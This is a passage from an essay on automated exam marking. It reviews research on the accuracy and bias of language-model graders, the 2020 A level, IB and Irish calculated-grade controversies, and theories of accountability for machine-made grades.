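Other studies suggest that the kind of task matters more than the choice of model. For *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026), Kay, Rutherford and colleagues gave 50 first-year bioscience essays to two versions of ChatGPT. The average marks looked plausible, but the marks for individual essays ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. On one of the seven criteria the gap reached 40. The researchers' statistical model predicts that ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50, and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80. Only one academic had marked each essay,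 so unreliable human marks may explain some of this narrow spread. But Jisc's *EduMark AI* (2025) describes a similar pattern at London South Bank University, which tried an AI marker on more than 200 pieces of work, including lab reports and posters. The AI's marks matched those of staff in the middle of the range but differed at the extremes.

Kay and colleagues also found a problem resembling a marking-order effect in the software. When they fed essays one after another into the same chat, with only the rubric for guidance, both versions' averages rose to about 73, against a human average of 66, and the range of marks shrank further. They could not explain these changes and did not test whether an essay's position in the sequence affected its mark.

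The clearest contrast between tasks comes from physics. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested five models on structured questions and on scripts made up of short essays. They measured how closely the models' rankings of the work matched those of human markers, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Every model scored above 0.8 on school and textbook questions when given the correct solution, but the models scored close to 0 on the essays. However, earlier AI systems had written the answers to the structured questions, and the researchers regard the scores on those questions as an upper limit for real students' work.

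The human markers did no better on the essays. Five of them marked every script, and the average correlation between any two was 0.05, so there was hardly any agreed ranking for a machine to reproduce. When the researchers showed the models some example essays with their marks, the models' combined marks moved to within about 3 marks of the human average, closer than the 7 marks that typically separated two humans. But the models still ranked the essays no better than chance. They had learned roughly what marks people give, but not which essays get them. A department that checked only the average error would have concluded that the models marked better than its staff.

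Training a model on one person's marking has produced some good results. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports on models trained on an examiner's marks for handwritten university exams. The best one reached a QWK of 0.73 with that examiner, while pairs of human markers averaged 0.55. The comparison favours the model because it was trained on that examiner's marks. When the researchers ran their trained models five times with some randomness left in, 50% to 64% of the marks for individual criteria changed at least once. OpRaise set its models to their least random setting, and Claude and Gemini then gave identical marks at least 98% of the time.

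The University of Passau's *Passau study shows* (2025) describes a way to test a machine without assuming that human examiners are right. Researchers took 300 answers from economics students, replaced one of the examiners with GPT-4, and checked whether agreement within the group rose or fell. GPT-4 ranked answers about as well as a person, but it awarded points more generously than the examiners, in some cases by almost a whole grade.

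### Which students lose marks

A difference in average marks between two groups does not prove unfair marking, since one group may have written better essays. Researchers usually check whether a machine is harsher than human markers on one group's work and more lenient on another's. But a machine that copies the human markers' prejudices will pass this test.

Second-language writers have received the most attention. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes an earlier test by Liu, Qi and Lu, who trained GPT-3.5 to score TOEFL essays by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers. The model was more lenient than human raters towards all four groups, and most lenient towards German speakers. Such uneven leniency can disadvantage some applicants when the groups compete for the same university places.

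Human markers are not neutral either. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) compared how native speakers and six language models rated emails in Japanese. The native speakers rated emails by non-native writers lower on all three qualities they judged, especially fluency. The models tended to do the same, although nobody had told them who wrote each email. Their ratings also varied with the learners' first language, while the human raters marked all learners down alike. The study used emails, not exam answers, but it suggests that a university switching from human markers to software would replace one bias with a slightly different one.

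A machine may be biased in a particular part of the mark. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that models were stricter than people on mechanical matters such as spelling. This may be because human raters often know they are reading a learner's work and adjust their expectations, while a model without that information may apply a native speaker's standard. OpRaise's finding about vocabulary and complex sentences is consistent with this. A student who explains a theory correctly but in short, plain sentences could lose marks for writing that way. OpRaise warns universities to check that any system they adopt complies with equality law.

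*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), on a French-language test used for immigration and citizenship, found no overall bias by gender, language of use or task. But it also looked at individual essays, including one whose writer had regularly put "è" where French needs a plain "e". The system struggled with this error, though a native reader would understand it at once. A group average can hide a problem that affects only a few writers.

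Research on dialect and ethnicity gives cause for concern about machine marking but few precise figures. According to *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models show more bias against dialects when they compare texts side by side, which would matter to anyone planning to have them rank essays in pairs. Williamson reports that several studies have found that automated marking performs differently across demographic groups. The gaps between e-rater and human raters on the GRE are an example, but e-rater works so differently from a language model that its results are a poor guide to newer systems. Someone would have to test each system on work from the students it will mark.

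### Many small errors and one large one

Suppose our A level student's paper has ten questions worth 8 marks each, and a different examiner marks each one. If each examiner is typically about a mark out, in either direction, the errors partly cancel, and the total will typically be out by about 3 marks (the square root of 10). Now suppose one machine marks all ten answers and takes a mark off each because the student writes plainly. These errors don't cancel, so the student loses 10 marks out of 80.

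Across a large cohort, scattered errors push some students' marks up and others down, so the average stays about right. The machine's error, however, lowers the mark of every student who writes that way, in every school that uses the machine. Anyone who later compared the results of two schools, or of native and second-language speakers, would find a difference in attainment that the machine's error had partly caused.

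An error that affects every student equally is much less serious than one that affects only some. Fox and colleagues found that, on English essays, models differed mainly in how harshly they marked. If one model had marked everyone, an exam board could correct for this by adjusting every mark by the known difference or by moving the grade boundaries, and no student would be worse off. Moving the boundaries doesn't help when an error affects only some students, because the board sets the same boundaries for the whole cohort.

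A second opinion is also less useful when it comes from another machine, because averaging the marks offers little protection if both are wrong for the same reason. In OpRaise's study, the models' marks agreed more with one another than with people's marks. Yeadon and colleagues found 13 wrong answers to which all five models gave full marks when they had no solution to check against. Most were plausible-looking calculations with the wrong number at the end. Supplying the solutions removed most of these errors but slightly increased the number of correct answers to which every model gave zero. When the researchers supplied deliberately false solutions, every model gave zero on five more questions to an answer that human markers had judged fully correct.

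Human examiners can also share a prejudice, as the Japanese raters did. If every examiner on a panel marks down the same kind of writing, their errors won't cancel out either. Such a pattern is easier to find in a consistent machine, because researchers can run thousands of altered essays through it, which would be impractical with a panel of examiners. Once they have found the fault, a board can correct it for everyone at once. But somebody has to look for it, and until they do, people can mistake the machine's consistency for accuracy.

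Williamson cites an argument by Newton that the public tolerates random error in exams more readily than bias, because exams exist partly to replace bribery and nepotism as ways of allocating opportunities. Random error involves no favouritism, but students can still lose places because of it. Going by HEPI's figures, it seems to affect students of English and history more than students of maths and physics.

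OpRaise found a similar attitude in its focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students, a sample too small to represent universities in general. Participants tolerated differences between human markers, and some welcomed them as a sign of individual judgement, but they were less willing to accept inconsistency from AI. Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. One worried that nobody important would read an essay someone had worked hard on. Staff suspected that universities would use the technology to cut jobs. Yet participants found it hard to tell human comments from AI comments of similar length, so their objection to AI marking does not seem to depend on the quality of the comments.

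## What went wrong when formulas set grades in 2020?

The markers in those studies, human and machine, all had work to mark, but in summer 2020 England's exam boards had no exam scripts. On 18 March the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, had cancelled the exams to slow the spread of Covid-19, and Ofqual had to find another way to award GCSEs and A levels. It chose to use a formula, but the A level grades this produced lasted only four days.

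The boards had few earlier results to use. As Steven Proud explains in an article for the Economics Observatory, reforms had cut back coursework, and only a minority of students still took AS levels the year before their A levels. Ofqual therefore asked schools for the grade teachers thought each student would most likely have achieved in each subject, and for a ranking of the students in that subject from strongest to weakest. Ofqual wanted the ranking because research suggests that teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their results, according to its *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

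Teachers' predictions would have put 37.7% of A level entries at A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted what their students would do on a good day. That is reasonable for one student, but in any real exam some students have a bad day. Some schools were also more optimistic than others. Williamson had told Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to previous years as far as possible, so it decided to adjust the predictions.

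### From a school's past to a student's grade

For each subject in each school, the formula predicted what share of students would reach a given grade or better:

P = (1 − r)C + r(C + q − p)

- C is the share of the school's earlier students who reached that grade or better, over three years for A levels.
- p is the share of those earlier students who would have reached it if they had done as well as students across the country with similar GCSE results.
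- q is the same national prediction for the class of 2020.
- r is the proportion of students with usable GCSE records, either in the 2020 class or among the earlier students, whichever is lower.

The formula simplifies to P = C + r(q − p). The difference q − p shows whether the new class had stronger or weaker GCSE results than its predecessors, and r sets how much that difference counts. If nobody had a usable record, r would be 0 and the formula would give the class the school's past results.

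In an invented class of twenty, sixteen students have GCSE records, so r is 0.8. Their GCSE results are rather weaker than those of earlier classes. The table shows the percentage of students reaching each grade or better.

| Grade | C (past results) | p | q | P (prediction) | Students who get this grade, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 10 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| A | 25 | 24 | 19 | 21 | 2–4 |
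| B | 50 | 48 | 43 | 46 | 5–9 |
| C | 80 | 76 | 66 | 72 | 10–14 |
| D | 95 | 94 | 89 | 91 | 15–18 |
| E | 100 | 99 | 94 | 96 | 19 |
| U (fail) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 |

For grade A, the sum is 25 + 0.8 × (19 − 24) = 21. To turn the shares into grades, the boards worked down the teachers' list. Each student in a class of twenty takes up 5% of the list, and the boards used the middle of that 5%, (rank − 0.5) ÷ 20, as the student's position. The fifth student is at 22.5%, just outside the 21% who get an A or better, and so gets a B. The twentieth is at 97.5%, outside the 96% who pass, and so fails, although nobody taking the subject at this school had failed in the previous three years.

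These grades were still provisional. The boards converted each student's position into a notional mark and set national cut-offs on those marks, which could move a student near a boundary up or down a grade. Senior examiners normally read scripts at this stage, but in 2020 they had no student work to look at.

Students in real schools also received fails like the one at the bottom of the invented class. FFT Education Datalab, a research group that analyses school data, published one school's figures for a subject with 27 students. Nobody had received a U there between 2017 and 2019. The calculation predicted that 2.3% would in 2020, which is less than one student (3.7%), but one student still received a U.

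In a class of this size, a student's own predicted grade had no effect on the result, and their GCSE results counted only as part of the class's overall profile. A student who had been ill during their GCSEs could therefore lower the A level grades available to classmates. The school's record also limited exceptional students. If the formula predicted that 1% of a class of twenty would get an A*, even the top student would miss out, because the formula placed them 2.5% from the top.

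Schools whose students usually did better than their GCSEs predicted had a further complaint. *A cutting re-mark* (Paulden, 2020) gives the example of a school whose students typically finish a whole grade above prediction and whose 2020 class is unusually strong. C already includes the school's past success, but q − p comes from national patterns, so the formula adds the extra good grades where an average school would have gained them, which is too low on the scale for this school. This shrinks the school's advantage from a full grade to about 0.65 of a grade. Paulden is a governor of a specialist maths school and so had an interest in the matter, but the example follows from the formula Ofqual published.

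### The exception for small classes

Past results are a poor guide when few students have taken a subject, so Ofqual gave teachers' predicted grades more weight in small classes. It measured class size as the harmonic mean of the number of students in 2020 and the number in the earlier data. This kind of average stays low if either number is low. If the average was below 5, students received their teachers' predicted grades. If it was above 15, Ofqual gave the predicted grades no weight. In between, it blended the predictions with the formula's results. A school with 6 students in 2020 and 12 in the earlier data had an average of 8, so the teachers' predictions supplied 70% of its grade distribution and the formula 30%.

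Because schools' predictions were generous, this exception favoured minority subjects. In Latin, 72% of schools had classes small enough to keep their predicted grades, compared with 9% in maths. The share of Latin grades at A or above was almost 20 percentage points higher than the national statistical prediction, while in maths the difference was 0.4 points.

It also seems to have favoured private schools, which tend to enter fewer students. The share of their grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.0 points in comprehensives and 0.3 points in sixth-form and further education colleges. The exception may not account for all of this, since the students had changed too. At grade C or above, private schools gained slightly less than comprehensives, but the most selective universities asked for top grades.

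Paulden suspected that larger classes had been graded more harshly to offset this generosity. Ofqual had considered doing that to keep national results level, but it let them rise instead, and in almost every subject they finished above prediction. The exception therefore didn't lower grades in large classes, but students in those classes had to compete for university places with students who had kept their teachers' predictions.

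### Four days in August

The boards issued the results on 13 August. They had lowered 39.1% of the A level grades that schools in England had predicted and raised 2.2%. Most changes were by a single grade, but about 1,400 results fell by three or more. National results had gone up, with 27.6% of entries at A or above, but this didn't help applicants who missed an offer by one grade after their teachers had expected them to meet it.

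Within hours, head teachers complained that many of the grades made no sense, and students later protested outside the Department for Education. The Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". As Paulden points out, the calculation contained no artificial intelligence; a team of people had written every step by hand.

The appeal system did not address most students' complaint. Only schools could appeal, mainly on the grounds that a board had used the wrong data or that a school's past results were a bad guide to its present students. Nobody could appeal against the teachers' ranking. Just before results day, ministers promised that a good mock exam result would also be grounds for appeal. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them the same evening.

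Schools had little information with which to check a grade. FFT Education Datalab complained that the report it had seen gave a single adjustment for each grade, without showing how much came from GCSE results and how much from the national cut-offs. Schools also lacked the GCSE measures and national tables needed to repeat the calculation. Ofqual had published a 319-page technical report, but even Datalab, which specialises in this kind of data, at first misunderstood how the formula treated a school's past success and corrected its article the next morning.

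On 17 August the government abandoned the calculated grades. Students received their teachers' predicted grade, or the calculated one if it was higher. The change came too late for some, because popular courses had already filled up. Some universities offered these students incentives to wait until 2021, which left fewer places for students in the year below.

### The grades that replaced them

Since students kept whichever grade was higher, at least 37.7% of A level entries in England ended at A or above, about one and a half times the share in 2019. This is strong evidence that the grades were generous overall, but it does not show which students' grades were too high, because nobody had sat the exams and there were no results to compare the predictions with. Students at schools that predicted cautiously may have ended up worse off than equally good students elsewhere, which was the unfairness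 Ofqual had set out to prevent.

Teachers' judgements can also treat groups of students differently. Research by Murphy and Wyness, cited in Proud's Economics Observatory article, found that schools' predictions for university applications were lower for high-achieving students in state schools than for similar students in private schools. Teachers make those predictions much earlier and with less information, so the finding may not apply to the 2020 grades. In November 2020, Ofqual analysed the final results and found no evidence of systematic bias against disadvantaged students. But the analysis compared 2020 with earlier years, so it could show only whether the change of method widened the gaps between groups, not whether the existing gaps were fair.

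### The International Baccalaureate

The International Baccalaureate (IB), whose school programmes span more than 150 countries, had run into similar trouble a month earlier. The IB did have coursework to assess, which students' teachers graded and outside examiners then reviewed. It combined the coursework with teachers' predicted grades and a measure of "school context" based on past results. O'Hare and Amparbeng's *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures* reports that the IB did not disclose how much weight each carried. The IB also declined to publish the model and denied that it was an algorithm, according to Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities*.

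The July results were lower than many students had expected, and complaints reached Norway's data protection regulator. Grades are personal data, and European law requires organisations to process such data fairly, accurately and transparently. On 8 August the regulator issued a draft decision ordering the IB to redo the grades. One of its objections, according to the University of Bergen's *Invitation to guest lecture with Tobias Judin*, was that the IB had confined students to a segment based on their school's history, even though all students are different. That objection would have applied just as well to the English formula.

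This decision was still a draft, which the IB had until 21 August to contest, although O'Hare and Amparbeng write as though it were already binding. By 17 August the IB had itself adjusted its results, promising that no grade would go down. Its lawyers also denied breaking the law and argued that the case belonged to the British regulator because the IB's relevant operations were in Cardiff, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020).

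In December the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2020) wrote to the IB on behalf of a group of students, asking it to reconsider their cases and give proper weight to their teachers' predictions. The firm called the IB's final method opaque and its results manifestly unfair. It was arguing for its clients, but the complaint about secrecy is hard to dismiss because the IB had not disclosed its original model.

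### Ireland

Ireland's government had time to learn from England before 7 September, when it issued calculated grades for the Leaving Certificate, the exam at the end of secondary school. Its model also adjusted teachers' estimates statistically, but a week before the results, ministers removed schools' past performance from the model. The education department lowered about 17% of the teachers' estimates, less than half the proportion lowered in England.

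Later that month the department learned of mistakes in the computer code, which a contractor had written. The program should have judged the strength of each class by students' results from an earlier state exam in Irish, English and maths, plus their two best other subjects, but it had used their two worst instead. About 6,100 students received higher grades after the correction, and the department did not lower the grades that the errors had raised. For several weeks, students had held grades calculated by a different rule from the one people had discussed and approved.

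In *Sherry v Minister for Education* (2021), a student with a strong academic record at a private school in Dublin argued before Ireland's High Court that removing the school's strong past results had unfairly lowered the student's grades. The court rejected the claim. Protesters in England had objected to a formula that did use past results, and students at schools with weak records had good reason to object. No choice of data would have satisfied both them and the Dublin student, because a student's grade depended partly on a decision about how to treat schools, whether or not past results were used.

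### Fair to the cohort, unfair to the student?

Ofqual had a stronger case for adjusting the grades than the formula's quick withdrawal suggests. If the boards had accepted every teacher's prediction, two equally good students could have received different grades because one had more optimistic teachers. Students from 2020 would also compete for jobs and university places with people graded in stricter years. Under the formula, the share of results at A or above rose by broadly similar amounts in every region of England, between 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points.

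Ofqual also tested the formula on 2019 data and found that it predicted the exact grade about as often as ordinary marking produces the definitive one. Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it used the order in which students actually finished, which Paulden describes as "peeking". Teachers would have ranked some students in the wrong order, so the formula would have given more wrong grades than the test suggested.

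The formula also failed to treat students equally. A student whose teachers predicted an A would keep it in a class of four, while a student with the same prediction in a class of forty might get a B. Ofqual had a sound statistical reason for the difference, but it still treated students differently because of the size of their class, which they had no say in.

Teachers had judged every student twice, once to predict a grade and once to decide a rank, so the usual objection that nobody had judged the individual needs qualifying. For larger classes, Ofqual kept the rank and discarded the predicted grade. In the invented class, somebody who knew the twentieth student had judged them weaker than the nineteenth, but nobody had decided that they deserved to fail, and their teachers may well have predicted a D.

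Ofqual compared its adjustment to coursework moderation, in which an exam board can change a whole school's marks. But a moderator first reads some of the work the school's students did that year. The 2020 adjustment was based largely on the results of other people, most of whom had already left the school.

Exams give wrong grades too, and in English language and literature the grade matches the definitive one only about half the time. But a student who gets a wrong grade in an exam has written answers that an examiner can mark again. The twentieth student had no chance to avoid a U by sitting an exam, and there was no script to re-mark afterwards. Strong students at schools with weak records were especially at risk of getting a wrong grade from the formula, and an exam would have given them a chance to do better than their school's past results. A grade should be evidence of what an individual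 student can do, and a formula can get the national totals right without providing that evidence.

### People at every step

People made every decision that led to these grades. Williamson set the aim. Ofqual's staff worked with technical experts in April and May to compare several models, and chose this one. Teachers ranked the students, head teachers vouched for the rankings, and the boards ran the calculation.

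Some of those decisions could easily have been different. Ofqual considered a rule that would have given teachers' predictions some weight in every class, about 23% where the average class size was 20, but rejected it because it wanted statistics alone to determine grades in the larger classes. No one limited how far a grade could fall, either. The Economics Observatory article notes that no one sense-checked the results that dropped by three grades or more, although checking 1,400 cases would have been little work compared with the 718,276 that the boards processed.

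When the twentieth student asked why they had failed, each of these people could pass the question on. The teachers had predicted a pass, the board had followed Ofqual's rules, and Ofqual had followed the minister's instruction about the national results without considering any individual student. Data protection regulators faced this problem in an Italian case about delivery riders, where decisions still counted as automated even though staff had set the system's parameters, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022).

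English students got their grades changed because they knew which minister and which regulator to blame, and could put pressure on both. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned before the end of August. IB students had a harder time. As O'Hare and Amparbeng point out, they were spread across the world, and the IB sits outside any national education system, so they had no single politician to hold responsible.

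## What does it mean to be accountable for a grade?

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens complains that people use "accountability" for almost anything good about a public body, and he narrows it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament or a line manager, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, the grades given to England's students in 2020 came with accountability that the IB's students largely lacked.

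Each part of the definition matters in grading. A lecturer who explains a mark as a favour is not accountable for it, because the lecturer could have refused. A lecturer who must answer students' questions, but whose answers nobody can act on, is answerable but not fully accountable. Bovens requires possible consequences because without them the actor is only supplying information. The consequences don't have to be punishments; bad publicity counts, and so does a forum's power to overturn the decision. An appeal panel that can raise a mark therefore holds someone to account even if nobody loses a job.

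### One wrongly failed essay

Suppose an exam board runs a college entrance exam in history, which consists of one essay marked out of 40, with a pass mark of 20. The board has bought an automated grader from a software company, which made it by fine-tuning a general language model on essays the board's examiners had already marked. The grader returns only a number. In tests, it gave the same pass or fail result as a panel of senior examiners on 96% of essays.

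This year 50,000 people sit the exam. One candidate's essay opens with a long account of a view that the rest of the essay argues against, and the grader gives it 17. A teacher whom the board pays to check marks has 300 essays to get through in an eight-hour day, about a minute and a half each. The teacher sees the essay and the 17 on screen and clicks "accept". The candidate fails and loses a college place. Months later, three senior examiners happen to reread the essay and agree that it deserved 24.

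The question of who is accountable for the fail is easily confused with other questions, such as what caused it. The grader caused it, and so, more remotely, did the examiners whose marks it was built to reproduce. But causing the fail is not enough to be accountable for it. A bullet does the damage in a shooting but intends nothing, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, repeats the comparison.

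Blame requires a fault as well as a cause. If the company's developers did everything competent developers would do, they may not be to blame, and perhaps nobody is. But somebody may still owe the candidate an explanation. Cooper and colleagues point out that a society can make people answer for a harm they did not directly cause, because of their position or because they are best able to explain it.

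Liability is a legal duty to compensate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse it with responsibility in general. The board could meet its liability by refunding the exam fee and settling a claim for the lost college place, without giving the candidate any account of what went wrong with the mark.

The board might also publish the 96% figure and a long technical report. Bovens considers this kind of transparency necessary but not sufficient for accountability, because no particular forum has to examine what the organisation publishes. Ofqual published 319 pages on the 2020 formula, but this gave individual students nowhere to take a question.

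### What each party can explain, change and lose

| | What can it explain? | What could it have changed? | What can it lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Software company | How it built and tested the grader, but not why this essay got 17 | The training essays, the tests and the warnings it gave the board | The contract, and perhaps damages |
| Exam board | Why it bought the grader, what error rate it accepted and how it organised the checking | Whether to use the grader, how long checkers have, and what happens to essays near the pass mark | Reputation, customers and perhaps the right to award the qualification |
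| Teacher | What they looked at and why they accepted the mark | This mark, given enough time | Paid work and professional standing |

The grader's row is the least controversial. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) cites a 1979 IBM slide's warning that a computer can never be held accountable. It adds that a program can process only the kinds of information its designers equipped it to receive. The candidate could tell an examiner, "I described that view in order to attack it", and the examiner could look again, but this grader cannot take in the remark.

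Among the others, knowledge, control and risk are badly matched. The company knows the most about the software but nothing about the candidate. The board had by far the most control, but one bad mark will hardly hurt it. By accepting a grader that agrees with senior examiners 96% of the time, the board accepted around 2,000 doubtful decisions among 50,000 candidates, including some passes. The teacher controlled only a minute and a half of the process but could lose the work over a single essay.

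### Four barriers

In 1996 Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm done through computers. Cooper and colleagues update them for software that learns from data, and all four could arise in automated grading.

The first is the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed to the result that none of them clearly made the decision. The board can point to the company, and the company can point to the examiners' marks or to the firm that built the general language model. That firm designed its model for many uses and may never have considered exams, so it is unclear whose job it was to check that the model was suited to grading them.

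When many people contribute to a grading system, it can also be unclear who deserves an explanation. If the grader marks down every essay that opens with an opposing view, the board arguably owes an explanation to everyone who wrote that way, including people who passed with a lower mark than they deserved. Cooper and colleagues think developers can trace such harms with enough effort, and recommend checks at each stage of building a system as well as at the end.

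Nissenbaum's next barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard of software. A grader that learns from examples makes this excuse more plausible, since no such system is right every time. But which errors count as unavoidable depends on what developers know. Once testers have learned to try essays with unusual openings, a company that doesn't try them is careless.

People can also use the computer as a scapegoat, as the Prime Minister did in 2020 when he blamed a "mutant algorithm". A more respectable way to do this is to point to the error rate. The company promised 96% agreement and delivered it, so it can present the candidate's fail as one of the expected errors. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined tumour detector that is 94% accurate, whose good overall performance becomes an excuse for not explaining an individual mistake. But somebody at the board accepted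 the remaining 4% by deciding that 96% was good enough for a college entrance exam.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong rights over their products but use contracts to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. If our company treats the grader's workings as a trade secret, the board can't answer questions about how the grader it bought works. That would be a poor excuse, because the board did not have to sign the contract. Cooper and colleagues add that makers sometimes deflect blame onto users. In our case, the company could say that the teacher should have caught the error.

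### The person nearest the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the nearest human operator often takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, while the technology keeps its reputation. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's two main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring it. They misread the situation and held the nose up when they should have lowered it, and the plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. French investigators cited a combination of causes, including training and feedback from the aircraft's systems.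 American news reports focused on the pilots and mentioned only further down that Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the part. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, as they did before software did most of the flying.

Similarly, the teacher's name is on the record, but the teacher plays a minor part in a largely automatic process. Unlike the pilots, who had confusing instruments and minutes to live, the teacher had the whole essay on screen, and a competent historian could have seen in ten minutes that 17 was wrong. The teacher would deserve much of the blame if the board had allowed ten minutes, but it allowed a minute and a half, so most of the blame belongs to whoever set that pace.

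The accidents Elish describes show that operators can take more blame than they deserve, but not how often this happens. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not see the fault, and by the time the public heard of the accidents, months of inquiry had traced it to the software. A wrongly failed essay also tends to be discovered slowly and with little publicity, so the teacher, like everyone else involved, may escape blame.

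People who check automated grades can miss out on credit even when nothing goes wrong. A post on AIhub, a website about AI research, extends Elish's idea by observing that people near the machine constantly correct its errors while the machine gets credit for being reliable. When a teacher catches a bad mark, the automated grader looks more reliable and therefore a better purchase.

### Is there sometimes nobody to blame?

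In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias makes the more radical claim that with some machines, it would be unjust to blame anyone. We can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. With ordinary objects, it is usually easy to tell who is responsible. If I use a candle properly and burn my house down, I am responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Control passes from the maker to me because I know from the instructions, written or understood, what to expect.

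Learning machines disrupt this arrangement because neither the maker nor the user can predict what the machines will do. Neither our company nor the board could have listed in advance the essays that the grader would undermark. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap.

Matthias finds two obvious ways of closing the gap inadequate. The first is to have an expert check every result and take responsibility for it, but if such experts were always available, nobody would need the machine. Our board faces this problem too, because it would save little if a teacher read all 300 essays carefully. The second is for the operator to cite statistics, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best performance. Matthias replies that such a figure does not settle who is responsible when a lift fails. The same objection applies to the board's 96%.

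The gap is narrower in grading than in Matthias's most striking examples, in which machines keep learning after their owners start using them. In one, a robot dog teaches itself to gallop and injures a child. The board's grader stopped learning before the exam, so the board could have tested it on thousands of essays first. The board could not have predicted every error, but it could have found out which kinds of essay the grader tended to get wrong.

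Matthias also assumes that society cannot do without learning machines, because simpler programs can't handle tasks such as exploring planets. That assumption is weak for exams, which people marked for generations without software. The board knew that the grader would make mistakes and had another way to mark the essays. The board controlled the choice of grader and can fairly be held accountable for it, even if nobody could have foreseen the 17.

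### Can the board answer for its tools?

Exam boards already answer for mistakes by thousands of examiners whom their senior staff have never met. They could answer for software in the same way. Bovens calls this corporate accountability, in which a forum holds the whole organisation responsible without having to work out which employee did what. It suits our candidate, who cannot trace the error through two software companies and the old essays.

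Bovens describes three alternatives. Under hierarchical accountability, the head of the organisation answers to the outside world and then questions the staff below. Under collective accountability, a forum can hold any member responsible for everything the organisation does, which is rarely fair except in small groups such as cabinets. Under individual accountability, the forum judges each person by their own contribution, as a medical tribunal judges a doctor. Bovens considers this the fairest way to impose penalties, and it would protect the teacher from being blamed for the board's timetable. The approaches can be combined, so that the board answers to the candidate and then finds out internally who should have done better.

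Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, replies to Matthias that what looks like a responsibility gap may be a failure to assign duties. Our board neglected several duties. It could have required the company by contract to disclose the training data and allow independent testing. It could also have named an official who had to approve the grader for this exam and defend the decision afterwards, and given the teacher enough time to read the essays near the pass mark.

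Even if everyone had performed these duties, the grader would eventually have marked an essay wrongly in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. Matthias would be right that nobody was to blame, but the candidate would still have lost a college place and would have no remedy unless someone had a duty to put the matter right. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for some harms of this kind, under which the party best able to prevent the harm pays compensation whether or not anyone can prove fault. A similar rule for accountability would require the board to explain and correct a wrong mark without waiting to establish whose fault it was, so the board would be accountable even when nobody was to blame.

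### This mark, or marks in general?

When the candidate asks why they failed, the board can most easily reply that its grader agrees with senior examiners 96% of the time and that a teacher checked the result. That is a reason for using the grader, but it doesn't show whether this essay deserved 17, so the candidate could accept it and still have a complaint. A high agreement rate would not be enough under England's rules either. Williamson explains that they require assessors to understand the marking criteria and apply them accurately as well as consistently.

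The comparison between software and staff begins to fail when the board wants to know why a grade was given. If an examiner had given the 17, the board could have asked why, and the examiner might have admitted to mistaking the opening for the candidate's own opinion. With the automated grader, the board can ask only the company, which doesn't know. This difference is easy to exaggerate, though, because an examiner who marked the essay in June may not remember it in September.

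The candidate also needs to know how the grader arrived at the 17 less than whether the essay deserved it. Any competent examiner can judge that by reading the essay against the mark scheme, without knowing how the grader works. The three senior examiners did this and concluded that the board could not defend the mark.

A board can therefore answer for a particular machine mark only if a person judges the work. The board needs enough people who can mark well and have the authority to change a result, though this doesn't show that a person must judge every essay before the results come out. Williamson lists the loss of marking expertise among the risks of using AI, since people who no longer mark may lose the skill. A board that got rid of its examiners to save money would eventually have nobody who could defend its marks.

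Answering for a grade on request also helps only those who ask. Our candidate did not know for months that anything was wrong, and people who passed by mistake have no reason to complain.

### The examiner nobody meets

This comparison can make human marking look better than it is. An A level grade already comes from several people the student will never meet, so the problem of many hands predates the software. If the student's school challenges the result, the reply comes from the exam board.

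Inside the board, though, the anonymous examiner is accountable to a senior examiner, who can ask about a strange mark, judge the reply and stop the examiner from marking. Bovens notes that people adjust their conduct when they expect others to judge it, and an examiner who knows that the queue contains pre-marked answers has a reason to mark every answer carefully. That reason does not apply to grading software, though it does apply to the company and the board if they expect someone to test the software. Replacing the examiner with software therefore removes a link in the board's internal chain of accountability, but the student would not have received a personal explanation from the examiner anyway.

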